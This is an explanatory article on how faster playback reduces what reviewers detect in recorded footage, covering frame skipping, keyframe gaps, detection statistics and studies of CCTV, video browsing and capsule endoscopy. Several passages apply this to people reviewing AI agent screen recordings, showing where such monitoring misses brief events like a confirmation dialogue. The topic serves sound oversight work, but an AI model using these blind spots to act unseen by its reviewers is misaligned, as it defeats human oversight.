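# How Playback Speed Affects What Reviewers Detect in Recorded Footage

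## What changes on the screen when a recording is played faster

Playback speed is the number of seconds of recording that pass in one second of viewing. At 1x, or real speed, events take as long on the screen as they took in real life. At 4x, four seconds of recording pass in every second of viewing.

People speed up recordings because they pile up faster than anyone can watch them. *Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (Kurzhals, 2012), a diploma thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes surveillance projects with 8 to 646 cameras. It also cites a finding that, over 20 hours in shopping centres, staff watched the camera pictures only 15.9% of the time. If something happened during the rest of the time, somebody has to look for it afterwards. Students speed up lectures for similar reasons, and so do people who check the work of AI agents (programs that operate a computer on their own).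 These reviewers watch agent screen recordings, which are videos or series of screenshots of the display while the agent works. Eight hours of recording takes two hours to watch at 4x and one hour at 8x.

Viewers generally accept that they will miss something at those speeds. How much they miss depends partly on how the player produces the faster picture, which varies a good deal between players.

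### Exposure time

The simplest loss is time. Exposure time is how long an event stays on the viewer's screen:

exposure time = recorded duration ÷ playback speed

A person who takes six seconds to cross a corridor is on the screen for one and a half seconds at 4x. Adaptive fast-forward changes the speed automatically with how much is happening, so each moment's duration is divided by the speed at that moment.

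Events also arrive closer together. The event rate, which is the number of things needing a judgement per minute of viewing, rises in proportion to speed. If an agent does something worth judging six times a minute, its reviewer faces 24 judgements a minute at 4x and 48 at 8x. *CAPQ-FAST* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faster playback from a reduced frame rate. Showing fewer pictures per second at real speed makes motion jerky but doesn't shorten any event. Faster playback puts more sights, sounds and meaning into each second, even when the motion stays smooth.

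The formula assumes that 1x on the player is real speed, which isn't always true. Many recording systems vary their frame rate, capturing more pictures when something moves and fewer when nothing does. *Playback Speed*, a guide from the forensic video toolmaker Amped Software, says that most standard players ignore the time attached to each picture in such a file and play all of them at one average rate. If a recording averages 15 pictures a second but drops to 5 in quiet stretches, such a player shows those stretches at three times real speed when set to 1x, and at twelve times when set to 4x. Anything brief that happens there is on screen for a third of the time the viewer expects. If the footage has a clock in the picture, comparing it with a watch during playback will reveal the problem.

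### How players speed up video

A video is a sequence of still pictures called frames. A display redraws its image a fixed number of times per second, called its refresh rate, which limits how many different frames it can show each second. According to Kurzhals, most digital video has 24 to 30 frames per second, and many monitors and televisions refresh 50 to 60 times per second. Up to that limit, a player can speed up a recording by showing every frame for less time. A recording made at 30 frames per second and played at 2x needs 60 frames per second, the most a 60 Hz display can show. At 4x it would need 120, so the display can show only half the frames.

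Speeding up a video by showing only some of its frames is called frame skipping. When mpv, an open-source media player, times its frames to the display, it skips them according to the ratio between the video's frequency and the display's. By default, it still decompresses every frame but leaves out those that are too late to show. Song and colleagues built a similar test player, which shortens the interval between frames up to 2x and also skips frames from 2x to 3x. They asked viewers to compare it with YouTube, TikTok, Kwai, VLC and KMPlayer at speeds from 1x to 3x. For video alone, viewers saw no noticeable difference in 88% of the comparisons with VLC, 96% of those with YouTube, and percentages in between for the other three. Common players therefore seem to produce much the same picture up to 3x, though a comparison by eye cannot establish how each one works internally.

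Other software starts skipping earlier. Kurzhals's programs write the sped-up video at 25 frames a second whatever the speed. Each recorded frame receives a display time, in milliseconds, of

1000 ÷ (frame rate × playback speed)

The program adds up these times and outputs a frame whenever the total reaches 40 ms. At 1x each frame counts as 40 ms, so every frame appears. At 4x each counts as 10 ms, so one frame in four appears, and at 20x, the highest speed in the thesis, one in twenty appears. A file exported this way at 2x is already missing half the frames, and slowing it down will not restore them, so a reviewer who wants to see them needs the original.

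One alternative to frame skipping is blending, which averages all the recorded frames that each displayed picture replaces, much like a long-exposure photograph. No frame is left out entirely, but moving objects smear. In *Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization*, Hoferlin, Kurzhals and colleagues (2012) tested both methods and two newer ones on 24 people, and treated the choice as a trade-off between identifying objects and perceiving motion.

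### Players that show only keyframes

Video compression can lead to a much coarser kind of skipping. It stores an occasional frame as a complete picture, called a keyframe or I-frame, and stores the frames in between mostly as changes from their neighbours. Rebuilding all the in-between frames at high speed takes a lot of processing, so some players show only the keyframes.

The speed at which this begins varies by product. Recorders in one VIVOTEK series do it at any speed above 1x, according to the company's *Why is the video playback choppy or jumpy*. AxxonSoft's Intellect 4.10.4 surveillance software does it at 10x forwards and 6x backwards for two common video formats. Another AxxonSoft product, Axxon PSIM, does it at 12x, though administrators can change that threshold. Below the threshold, a slow computer may not process every frame in time, so a viewer who selects a speed between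 2x and 10x may see little change in speed.

How much footage keyframe-only playback skips depends on the spacing of the keyframes, which is usually chosen to save storage or bandwidth. Hanwha Vision's *# XRN-6410B2 # GOV # Fast playback # I-frame*, a support page from another recorder maker, describes a security installation where playback at 2x skipped whole stretches of the scene. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second with one keyframe in every 240 frames, so fast playback showed one picture for every eight seconds of recording. Hanwha Vision recommends a keyframe every 30 to 60 frames, or every one to two seconds. VIVOTEK describes a bandwidth-saving setting that stops its recorders from storing keyframes while nothing moves, and advises turning it off for smoother fast-forwarding.

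Screen recordings can have far wider gaps between keyframes. Citrix's *Enable fast seeking* describes an optional feature of the company's session recorder that makes a keyframe every 60 seconds by default. An administrator can set the interval anywhere from 10 to 1,800 seconds. Citrix provides these keyframes for jumping to a point in a recording, not for fast playback, but a preview built from them at the default setting would have one picture a minute.

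Faster playback often removes sound too. Intellect plays no recorded sound during fast playback, and the streaming player described in Adobe's *Limitations and behavior at various rates of playback* shows only keyframes in fast-forward mode and turns off sound and captions. The standard for web pages, WHATWG's *The video element*, lets browsers drop frames and play choppy or muted audio at any rate other than exactly 1.0. Browsers also mute the sound when the speed is outside a useful range, according to MDN's *HTMLMediaElement*, a reference for web developers. A reviewer who relies on hearing an error chime should check that it is still audible at the chosen speed.

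### A 1.5-second dialogue at different speeds

Suppose a confirmation dialogue box opens while an AI agent is working on a computer. The agent clicks a button, and the box closes 1.5 seconds after it opened. The recording runs at 30 frames a second, so the box appears in 45 frames. The reviewer has a 60 Hz display and a player that skips frames only when the display can't show them all.

| Playback speed | Exposure time | Distinct frames containing the dialogue |
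|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1,500 ms | 45 |
| 2x | 750 ms | 45 |
| 4x | 375 ms | about 22 |
| 8x | 188 ms | about 11 |

The last column is the exposure time multiplied by the refresh rate, capped at the 45 frames that exist. (At 1x, each frame stays up for two refreshes.) If the sped-up footage is exported at 30 frames a second, the counts at 2x, 4x and 8x would be roughly 22, 11 and 6. All of these figures are calculated and don't measure viewers' performance.

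At 8x, the dialogue box still appears on the screen in eleven frames. Because the box does not move, these frames look alike and the skipped ones contained nothing extra, but the reviewer has less time to see it.

For things that move, the skipped frames matter more. Kurzhals connects frame skipping with change blindness, the failure to notice even large changes in a scene. In an experiment by Simons and Levin, a stranger asked passers-by for directions, and a different person took the stranger's place while a door passed between them. Only half the passers-by noticed. Rensink and colleagues found that people take much longer to spot a change in a picture when blank grey fields keep interrupting it. Skipped frames also make an object jump from one place to another, without the movement in between that would have drawn the viewer's attention.

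Now suppose there is only one frame for every two seconds of recording. The agent's software may have saved a screenshot every two seconds, or the player may show only keyframes at the wider of Hanwha Vision's recommended spacings. If the dialogue opens within the half-second after one picture, it has closed again before the next. That is half a second out of every two, so the dialogue is absent altogether about a quarter of the time. For any event shorter than the gap between pictures,

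chance of absence = 1 − (recorded duration ÷ gap between pictures)

With the eight-second gap from Hanwha Vision's case, the same dialogue appears in none of the pictures 81% of the time. The formula assumes that the event's timing is unrelated to the timing of the pictures. An agent that takes screenshots just after each of its actions would break that assumption, and could always miss one kind of dialogue and always catch another.

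Playback speed does not appear in this formula. Going back to 1x restores frames that the player is dropping, but neither a change of speed nor careful viewing can recover frames that were never recorded.

When a picture does catch the dialogue, the dialogue stays up until the next picture replaces it. At 4x that is 500 ms, longer than the 375 ms in the table. The average exposure is still 375 ms, because a picture catches the dialogue only three-quarters of the time. With sparse frames, then, the dialogue no longer always appears, but it stays up longer when it does.

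### Three viewing tasks

Whether 375 ms is enough depends on what the viewer is trying to do.

Someone searching for a known target, such as a red car or the moment an agent opens a payment page, can compare what is on the screen with a description of the target and ignore everything else.

It is harder for viewers to prepare for an event nobody described in advance. Their only instruction may be "tell us if anything looks wrong", so they have to keep some attention on the whole picture and decide on the spot whether to report anything odd.

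Viewers have to connect events over time to understand what is going on. They can see every step an agent takes and still lose track of why it took them.

The 1.5-second dialogue could come up in any of these tasks. A reviewer told to look for a grey box with a red warning sign might only need to recognise its shape. A reviewer without that instruction would have to be looking at the right part of the screen and find the box odd. A reviewer judging whether the agent should have clicked "Yes" would have to read the text, which takes extra time, and remember the agent's task. So a result from one task is weak evidence about another. For example, viewers who find 90% of red cars at 4x might not notice 90% of the events they weren't told to look for.

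Song and colleagues had viewers watch clips on a phone and score, from 1 to 5, how easily they could see and understand the content. For the clips with the least motion, the average score fell by 0.69 points between 1x and 2x, and by 0.96 between 1x and 3x. For the clips with the most motion, it fell by 2.49 and 3.33. The speed that is too fast therefore varies with the footage. However, the scores mostly reflect how well viewers thought they understood a clip, and don't measure what they failed to notice.

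### Hits, false alarms and two summary scores

To measure detection, experimenters need footage whose contents they already know. The hit rate is the share of real events that the viewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clips without an event in which the viewer reports one. If a viewer watches 100 clips with an event and 100 without, and reports an event in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

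The hit rate on its own can mislead, because a viewer can raise it just by reporting more freely. Someone who reports every clip has a hit rate of 100% and has detected nothing. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", separates how well a viewer tells events from non-events from how readily the viewer reports. The idea behind it is that each clip leaves the viewer with some strength of impression that an event occurred, stronger on average when one did, and that the viewer reports whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. d' is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

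d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A d' of 0 means the viewer is guessing.

F1 is a different summary. It combines the hit rate with precision, the share of the viewer's reports that are correct:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

It runs from 0 to 1. The example uses a viewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms at real speed, and two invented results for the same viewer at a higher speed.

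| | Real speed | Faster, result A | Faster, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| d' | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.96 |
| F1, 100 clips with an event and 100 without | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| F1, 20 clips with an event and 1,000 without | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

In both A and B, the viewer now misses a quarter of the events instead of a tenth. In A, false alarms also fell and d' did not change, so the viewer became more cautious but can still tell events from non-events as well as before. In B, false alarms stayed the same and d' fell, so the viewer became less able to tell them apart. An instruction to report anything doubtful might therefore recover most of the lost hits in A, but in B it would add hits only by raising false alarms above their level at real speed.

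F1 depends more on how common events are. When half the clips contain an event, F1 is higher for real speed than for result A. When events are rare, the order reverses, because 10% of a thousand empty clips is a hundred false alarms, far more than the 18 hits. An F1 score from footage full of targets is therefore a poor guide to performance on footage where almost nothing happens, and two F1 scores are comparable only if events were about equally common in both sets.

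d' has a practical difficulty of its own, which is that it needs a count of non-events. Separate clips supply one. A continuous recording does not: a viewer who presses a key on seeing something leaves a record of hits, misses and false alarms, but nobody can say how many times that viewer rightly did nothing. An experimenter can cut the recording into equal segments and count the empty ones, but the answer then shifts with the length of the segments. F1 avoids the problem, since correct silence does not enter into it.

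## Searching fast-forwarded footage for a known target

In an experiment by Kurzhals, 24 people searched sped-up surveillance footage for a cartoon figure, and their performance was measured by F1 score. The experiment compared four ways of producing the fast picture, at 10x and 20x. The results show which kinds of fast picture make a target hard to find and give a rough idea of how fast an easy search can go. They don't show how much viewers lose by speeding up, because the experiment had no real-speed condition.

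### The Stuttgart experiment

Kurzhals used two recordings from public research collections. One is 15 minutes 16 seconds long and shows a car park with a road and a footpath. The other is 17 minutes 49 seconds long and shows a wide view of a busy street. Kurzhals added a walking figure to both, modelled on Wally from the *Where's Wally?* picture books but with duller clothes and no outlines to make it stand out less. The figure followed the same routes as the real pedestrians and appeared 13 times in the car park and 8 times in the street.

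The participants, mostly students in their twenties, pressed a quiz-show buzzer whenever they saw the figure. A symbol on the screen immediately showed whether they were right. A press counted as a hit if the figure was in view or had left within the previous two seconds. Everyone watched both scenes with all four methods, and each participant got a different one of the 24 possible orders of the methods. Kurzhals also made four versions of each clip, with the figure appearing at different times, so that people could not memorise when it appeared.

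The car park footage ran at 20x and the street footage, which had more to watch, at 10x. However, the thesis gives the length of the sped-up car park clip as 57 seconds, which matches 16x; at 20x it would last 46 seconds. Kurzhals had used 16x in a pilot, so the 57-second figure is probably left over from the pilot, but the clip may have run more slowly than the thesis states.

Two of the four methods were frame skipping and blending. The third, which I'll call repeated objects, shows the current frame sharply and adds see-through copies of each moving object at its earlier positions. The fourth, motion trails, draws a pale tail behind each moving object and a red arrow ahead of it to show where it is going. Motion trails work only if a person or software has already located every object in the recording.

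Kurzhals presents the F1 scores as box plots, which show their spread, and then tests each pair of methods for a difference:

| Methods compared | Car park at 20x | Street at 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skipping and blending | Frame skipping better (p < 0.001) | Frame skipping better (p = 0.04) |
| Frame skipping and motion trails | Frame skipping better (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.09) |
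| Frame skipping and repeated objects | No clear difference (p = 1.00) | No clear difference (p = 1.00) |
| Repeated objects and blending | Repeated objects better (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| Repeated objects and motion trails | Repeated objects better (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| Blending and motion trails | No clear difference (p = 0.14) | No clear difference (p = 1.00) |

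Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, adjusted for the number of comparisons. The tests treat the four sets of scores as coming from different people, although the same 24 people produced them all. That usually makes real differences harder to detect, so the large differences reported are probably real, but "no clear difference" is weaker evidence that two methods are equal.

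Ordinary frame skipping therefore did at least as well as any more elaborate method. Hoferlin and colleagues conclude in the published version of the study that repeated objects help with identification. They do compared with blending, but in the thesis they had no advantage over frame skipping.

Blending did badly because it smeared moving figures. According to Kurzhals, viewers could not recognise objects continuously at 20x unless the objects paused for a while. Kurzhals puts the limit for useful blending at about 10x, though it might do better with adaptive fast-forward. Blending's scores were poor but still too high, because people who saw it late in the session had learned where the figure could appear, and some of their hits were guesses. Changing the order of the methods did not cancel this out.

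With motion trails, some participants looked at the arrows and tails and overlooked the figure between them. But trails scored highest in a separate task, in which participants compared pairs of clips and chose the one that made movement easier to follow. Motion trails received 91 of a possible 144 points, frame skipping 86.5, repeated objects 59 and blending 51.5. Participants agreed with one another only slightly, so I wouldn't conclude from these scores that motion trails are better than frame skipping.

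### How easy the search was

The pilot produced the most encouraging result for fast viewing. Four people watched the car park at 16x, and their F1 scores were mostly around 100% with every method. These scores were too high to show differences between the methods, so Kurzhals made the task harder by raising the speed to 20x and adding figures in awkward places, such as inside a group of people or briefly at the edge of the picture.

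So people can search a quiet scene at 16x and find nearly every appearance of a target they have just been shown. Four people is a very small sample, but they would be unlikely to score that high if 16x were too fast to see anything. We can't tell from the main experiment where performance starts to fall, because the speed and the hiding places changed together. Comparing the two scenes doesn't help either, since the street differed from the car park in much more than speed.

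Several features of the task also made it easier than a real review:

- **The target was familiar and frequent.** Participants had seen the figure at normal speed before they started. In the car park it then turned up about once every four seconds. A real search may involve one appearance in several hours, or none, and staying alert for that long is a separate problem.
- **Participants got feedback.** Every press told them whether they had the right figure, so they could learn as they went. Nobody tells a real reviewer that the last report was wrong.
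- **The clips were short.** Each lasted under two minutes. Even so, many participants were visibly relieved when the task ended. One found the second scene so overwhelming that they gave every question the same low mark, and Kurzhals replaced that person with another participant.
- **The scoring was generous.** Two seconds of viewing at 20x covers 40 seconds of recording.

The figure appeared thirteen times in the car park clip, and a two-second grace period for each appearance adds up to 26 seconds in a clip that lasted 46 or 57 seconds. If the grace periods didn't overlap, a single press at a random moment would have counted as a hit about half the time, or more once the time the figure was in view is added. The same calculation for the street gives 16 seconds out of 107, or 15%, before adding the time in view. These are estimates from the design of the experiment, not measured guessing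 rates, but they suggest that the car park scores overstate how often people saw the figure.

F1 also gives misses and false alarms a similar weight. Kurzhals points out that in practice a miss should usually count for more. A reviewer who misses the right person may lose the case, which is worse than spending a few seconds on the wrong person.

### Why skipped frames hide changes

The jumps between frames that lead to change blindness are large at these speeds. At 20x, with 25 frames shown per second, consecutive frames are 0.8 seconds apart in the original footage. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about 1.1 metres in that time.

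When everything jumps with every frame, a real change is hard to tell from the other jumps. The viewer has to notice it by comparing the new frame with a memory of the last one, and people are bad at that.

*Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process* (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008), a review written for the British Home Office, describes how people miss many of the changes in what they watch. In one experiment, Levin and Simons told viewers to report every continuity error in some film clips, such as a scarf that an actor wore in one shot but not in the next. The viewers found about 22% of the errors. Other studies in the review found that people searching for changes detect a change to an object only if they are attending to that object when it happens, and that they notice changes more often when these matter to the meaning of the scene. People also underestimate how much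 they miss, even after somebody has explained the effect to them.

Frame skipping probably did so well in Stuttgart because participants didn't have to detect a change. The figure looked the same throughout, and they could recognise it from a single frame. The result should carry over best to other targets with a known appearance, such as a red car or a particular warning box. It is much weaker evidence about targets that consist of a change, such as a bag disappearing from a bench or a file from a folder.

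If the change is lasting, the reviewer may not need to fast-forward at all. Suppose a bag is there at the start of an eight-hour recording and gone at the end. The reviewer can check the midpoint, see which half contains the disappearance, and repeat with that half. Fifteen checks narrow eight hours to less than a second. This does not work if someone takes the bag away and brings it back.

Some experimental evidence suggests broken-up motion also makes behaviour harder to judge. Hillstrom and colleagues describe an experiment by Scott-Brown and Mann (2005) in which people looked for suspicious but non-violent behaviour in CCTV footage. Some saw it intact, and others saw it with a one-frame lag inserted between frames, which disrupted the motion. The lag significantly reduced detection in black-and-white footage. In colour footage, detection was lower to begin with and seemed to fall too,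 but not by enough to be sure. Hillstrom and colleagues suggest the colour scores may already have been too low to fall much further.

The experiment was about interrupted motion, not playback speed, and the review doesn't report the size of the drop. Kurzhals, citing Scott-Brown and Cronin (2007), makes the stronger claim that people perceive criminal behaviour much less well in time-lapse recordings than at normal speed. This comparison would be the most useful to a reviewer, but Kurzhals gives no numbers for it.

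How much a missing frame matters depends on how quickly the action changes. Hillstrom and colleagues cite a study of deaf people using videophones, in which lip-readers' understanding of speech differed between 10 and 15 frames per second but understanding of finger-spelling did not. Finger-spelling runs at about four letters a second, so even at 10 frames per second each letter appears in two or three frames. By the same reasoning, frame skipping should do little harm to a search for a parked van but considerable harm to a search for someone handing over an object.

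### Searching at 30x and above

Researchers who work on digital video libraries have tested much higher speeds, usually to find out whether people can quickly tell what a video contains.

Ding and Marchionini (1997), in *A Study on Video Browsing Strategies*, turned documentary clips of three to five minutes into slide shows. Software picked 23 to 25 stills to represent the scenes in each clip. (The researchers call these key frames, which are different from the keyframes that video compression creates.) Fourteen people watched five clips, each at a different rate, from 1 to 16 stills a second.

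Before each clip, participants read a list of 20 objects, of which 10 appeared in the stills. Afterwards they ticked the ones they had seen. They got a point for each object they ticked that had appeared and a point for each absent object they left unticked. Somebody who ticked everything, nothing or a random selection would score 10 on average.

The mean scores in the table below are measured, and the other two columns are calculated. Playback speed is calculated from the length of the clips and the number of stills. The last column shows how much of the distance from chance (10) to a perfect score (20) the mean score covers.

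| Stills per second | Equivalent playback speed (calculated) | Mean score out of 20 (measured) | Distance from chance to perfect (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7x to 13x | 16.3 | 63% |
| 4 | 29x to 52x | 14.9 | 49% |
| 8 | 58x to 104x | 14.4 | 44% |
| 12 | 86x to 157x | 12.4 | 24% |
| 16 | 115x to 209x | 12.8 | 28% |

These results look much weaker after correcting for chance. A score of 12.8 out of 20, or 64%, is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. At 16 stills a second, the whole clip lasted about a second and a half.

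Accuracy fell at higher playback speeds mostly because participants missed more of the objects in the footage. They rarely ticked objects that weren't there, even at the highest speeds.

The largest drop came between 8 and 12 stills a second. Ding, Marchionini and Tse, in *Previewing Video Data*, suggest there may be a threshold in that range, where each still is on screen for 83 to 125 milliseconds. That fits earlier research in which people needed about 100 milliseconds to understand a picture. But the study tested no rates in between, and each person saw only one clip at each rate, so the location of the threshold is uncertain.

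Ding and colleagues also calculate how much faster this could make viewing. If software takes one still from every 150 frames of a 30-frame-a-second video, each still represents five seconds, so showing eight stills a second covers the video at 40 times normal speed. They describe this as a large speed-up for people looking for specific details.

I think that is too optimistic for anyone who has to find every instance of something. At eight stills a second, participants scored less than halfway between chance and perfect. The test was also easier than a real search in one important way. The lists included only objects that were reasonably visible in the stills at the slowest rate, so an object that appeared between two stills could not count as a miss. But participants also had to work out what each clip was about while they looked for objects, and some said that the two tasks interfered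 with each other. People who were only searching might have scored higher.

Speed had less effect on participants' understanding of the general subject. They chose the best of four summaries roughly 60% to 70% of the time, with no clear difference between speeds. Guessing would give 25%. However, each clip had only one question, and scores varied widely with the clip's subject. People did well on the clip about the Apollo 11 astronauts and badly on the one about a particular battle of the American Revolutionary War.

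The best-known recommendation from this line of work is a maximum speed of 64x, which means keeping at least one frame in 64. It comes from a 2003 experiment by Wildemuth and colleagues, in which 45 people watched videos at 32x, 64x, 128x and 256x and completed six tasks at each speed. According to Kurzhals, the researchers sped up the videos by skipping frames and tested how well people recognised objects and actions and summarised the content.

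That advice applies to browsing. Someone choosing a video from a library wants to know whether it is worth opening, and failing to recognise one object rarely matters. For a reviewer who has to find every occurrence of a target, the missed object may be the reason for watching.

A calculation for the confirmation dialogue from the previous section shows the difference. In a recording made at 30 frames a second, keeping one frame in 64 leaves 2.1 seconds between frames. A dialogue open for 1.5 seconds would be missing about 30% of the time. Otherwise it would appear in a single frame, which lasts about 33 milliseconds when played at 30 frames a second.

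### How accurate people are at real speed

None of these experiments had people do the same search at 1x. The slowest speed was 10x in Stuttgart, 32x in the experiment by Wildemuth and colleagues, and roughly 7x to 13x in the slide shows. Hillstrom and colleagues found very little research on how well people review recorded CCTV, and relied heavily on studies of similar work, including live monitoring. Those studies can provide a rough baseline, and they show that people can make mistakes even at real speed.

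In a 1973 study by Tickner and Poulton, people watched television screens showing scenes in and around a prison and looked for particular events, such as someone throwing an object or parking in a certain place. They detected all of the events with one screen, 84% with four, 76% with nine, and about 60% with sixteen. The amount of activity on the screens also mattered. In an earlier study where almost nothing else was moving, people watching sixteen screens missed only 3% of moving targets.

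I wouldn't read these as estimates for faster playback, even though four screens at 1x show about as many events per minute as one similar screen at 4x. Faster playback shortens every event, whereas extra screens leave events at full length but divide the viewer's attention between places. The study does show that a higher event rate can go with more misses even when each event stays on screen for its normal time.

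Recognising a stranger is much harder than spotting an event. Hillstrom and colleagues report several experiments in which people matched a face from video to a photograph:

| Experiment | Footage | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and Thasen (2000) | Car park, filmed from six metres up | About 30% |
| Davies and Thasen (2000) | Close range, full face, in colour | 56% |
| Bruce and colleagues (1999) | High-quality video and photographs | 70% |

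In the car park experiment, participants could look at a still frame of the target for as long as they needed, but most still got it wrong. Experienced police officers also did very poorly with unfamiliar faces. Familiarity made a large difference. In another experiment, people who knew the target recognised 73% of poor-quality images.

If a reviewer searching for a stranger at 8x misses half the appearances, not all of those misses should be attributed to playback speed, because some reviewers would have missed many of the same appearances at 1x. The effect of the higher speed is the difference between the hit rates at 1x and 8x, so measuring it requires people who search the same footage at 1x.

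Tickner and Poulton found in 1975 that people watching a street did as well when looking for three wanted people as when looking for one. They did slightly worse with seven targets and considerably worse with twelve. A follow-up study found that people did much better when photographs of the targets showed them in the clothes they wore in the video. At a distance, people rely on clothing more than on faces. These findings suggest that a reviewer looking for a person at high speed should search for a coat or a bag, look for no more than about three targets at a time, and stop the video before trying to match a face.

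## Catching brief, rare or unexpected events

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which photographs the gut as it passes through. A doctor then searches the images for lesions (areas of damaged or abnormal tissue). A lesion may appear in only a few images, while one examination produces about 50,000 to 100,000 and often takes more than an hour to read, according to *A Current and Newly Proposed Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*.

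Finding a lesion in a capsule recording is harder than finding the cartoon figure in Stuttgart, because a lesion can be a red dot, a shallow ulcer or a lump, and many recordings contain none. It is also a cleaner test of speed, because the ordinary viewing mode shows every image the camera took, without skipping frames at higher speeds. Changing the speed changes only how long each image stays on the screen.

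### How fast doctors read capsule recordings

Doctors give their reading speed in images per second, which converts to playback speed like this:

playback speed = images shown per second ÷ images captured per second

The first capsule took two images per second, according to the Portuguese gastroenterology society SPG (2025), so a doctor who reads its recording at 15 images per second is watching at 7.5x. Some newer capsules take more images per second, which makes the playback speed lower at the same reading rate. For a capsule that takes six images per second, it would be 2.5x. The playback speeds below assume two images per second, which gives 57,600 images over eight hours and roughly fits the usual totals.

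In 2012, Zheng and colleagues published an experiment whose title ends "Physician Performance Is Disappointing". Seventeen doctors watched 24 clips, 18 of which contained something abnormal. They saw the images either one at a time or four at a time on a divided screen. According to gutsandgrowth's *Speed matters*, a doctor's blog post about the experiment, fewer than one image in a thousand was abnormal, and the clips together took about as long as one ordinary examination.

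How long each image stayed up depends on whether the software's frame rate counts individual images or whole screens. Nakamura, Murino and colleagues (2012), in *PTU-229 The effect of frame rate and view mode on lesion detectability*, timed readers on a clip in single, double and four-image view. At any given rate, the clip took equally long in every view, so the rate counts individual images, and a screen of four stays up four times as long as a single image would. The table assumes that Zheng's software counted the same way.

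| View and reading rate | Playback speed (calculated) | Time each image stayed up (calculated) | Lesions detected (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, 15 per second | 7.5x | 67 ms | 45% |
| One image, 25 per second | 12.5x | 40 ms | 26% |
| Four images, 20 per second | 10x | 200 ms | 47% |
| Four images, 30 per second | 15x | 133 ms | 43% |

Exposure time explains these results better than playback speed alone. The one poor result came at 12.5x, the only setting that showed each image for less than 67 ms. The fastest setting, 15x, did much better.

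But exposure time can't be the whole explanation either. Readers had three times as long with each image at 200 ms as at 67 ms, and they found almost nothing more. Perhaps 67 ms is enough to see most of the lesions these doctors would ever see, and they miss the rest for other reasons. Or perhaps the extra time does help, but having to look in four places cancels the benefit. With 200 ms for four images, readers have only 50 ms for each if they look at them in turn. A four-image screen at 60 images a second would also last 67 ms, so comparing it with single view at 15 images a second would show how dividing the screen affects detection.

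Even at the best setting, the doctors missed more than half of the lesions. They found 69% of angioectasias (small clusters of fragile blood vessels), 46% of masses and polyps, 38% of ulcers and erosions, and 17% of bleeding. Detection varied more between these types than between playback speeds, so the share of events people miss at 7.5x depends on the type of event.

Experience didn't help much. The reader who found the most abnormalities (78%) had read only 45 capsule recordings before, while the reader who found the fewest (17%) had read far more.

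### Nine combinations of view and rate

Nakamura and colleagues used one short clip with 60 images of angioectasias. Three experts and three novices watched it at 10, 15 and 25 images a second in each of the three views, in random order. They clicked a hand counter for every image in which they saw a lesion.

| Setting, averaged over the others | Mean count out of 60 | Share of the 60 (calculated) |
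|---|---|---|
| 10 images per second | 45 | 75% |
| 15 images per second | 31 | 52% |
| 25 images per second | 22 | 37% |
| Single view | 24 | 40% |
| Double view | 36 | 60% |
| Four-image view | 38 | 63% |

Showing four images at once, at 10 images a second, gave the best count, 51. Showing one at a time, at 25 a second, gave the worst, 14. By the calculation above, each image stayed on screen for 400 ms in the best condition and 40 ms in the worst. Experts averaged a count of 32 and novices 34.

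These results also suggest that exposure time isn't the only factor. Going from the four-image view to the single view cut exposure time to a quarter and lowered the count from 38 to 24, just over a third. Going from 10 to 25 images a second cut exposure time less, to two-fifths, but halved the count. A higher rate shortens exposure and also gives readers more images to judge each second, and both effects seem to lower the count. The comparison isn't exact, because the divided screen has drawbacks of its own.

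The counts probably exaggerate how many lesions readers would miss in practice. At 25 images a second the clip lasted 20 seconds, so a perfect reader would have had to click three times a second on average, and an impossible 25 times a second where lesion images came in a row. A doctor with a real patient only needs to notice a lesion once, then stop and go back. Clicks on a hand counter also can't be separated into hits and false alarms, so some may have been mistakes.

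### The European speed limits

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advises doctors to read capsule endoscopy footage at no more than 10 images a second in single view and 20 in views with two or more images. For a capsule that takes two images a second, those limits are 5 and 10 times the recording speed. In double view at 20 images a second, each image stays on screen for 100 ms, the same as in single view at 10, but the reader has twice as many images to judge each second.

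*Small-bowel capsule endoscopy and device-assisted enteroscopy for diagnosis and treatment* (Rondonotti, Spada and colleagues, 2018), the society's technical review, made the limits a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. Some of the studies it covers found few missed lesions at any reading speed, while others found that readers missed lesions at faster speeds. Most used 10 images a second in single view as their standard of comparison, so they can show that reading faster than this misses lesions, but not that 10 images a second is slow enough.

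These reading-speed limits still apply. Sidhu, Carretero and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures for small-bowel endoscopy*, expect each hospital unit to read at least 90% of its recordings within them. The *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* adopts the same figures and describes the loss from reading faster as small but measurable. The results above show a larger loss, but they came from clips chosen to contain brief lesions, and a disease that affects a long stretch of bowel is much harder to miss.

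Rondonotti and colleagues also advise slowing down in the upper part of the small bowel, where several studies found that reviewers missed more lesions. The capsule moves faster there, so a lesion appears in fewer images. Bile and foam can also hide the bowel wall. Reviewers of other footage could likewise slow down wherever the events that matter are shortest, even if little seems to be happening.

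### Fishing boats at 4x, 8x and 16x

Stahl and Carnes (2020), in *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program*, compared three playback speeds on video from fishing boats. The boats' lines each carry thousands of hooks and take about 12 hours to haul in. Cameras record the hauling, and reviewers count the fish the crew keeps, the catch it throws back, and any protected animals such as turtles.

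Three reviewers, all former observers on such boats, watched a total of 240 hauls, including repeat viewings. An observer on board had made a separate count of each haul. For fish that the crew kept, the reviewers' totals were 103% of the observers' at 4x, 102% at 8x and 101% at 16x. These fish are large, and the crew has to handle each one, so they stay in view long enough to be counted even at 16x.

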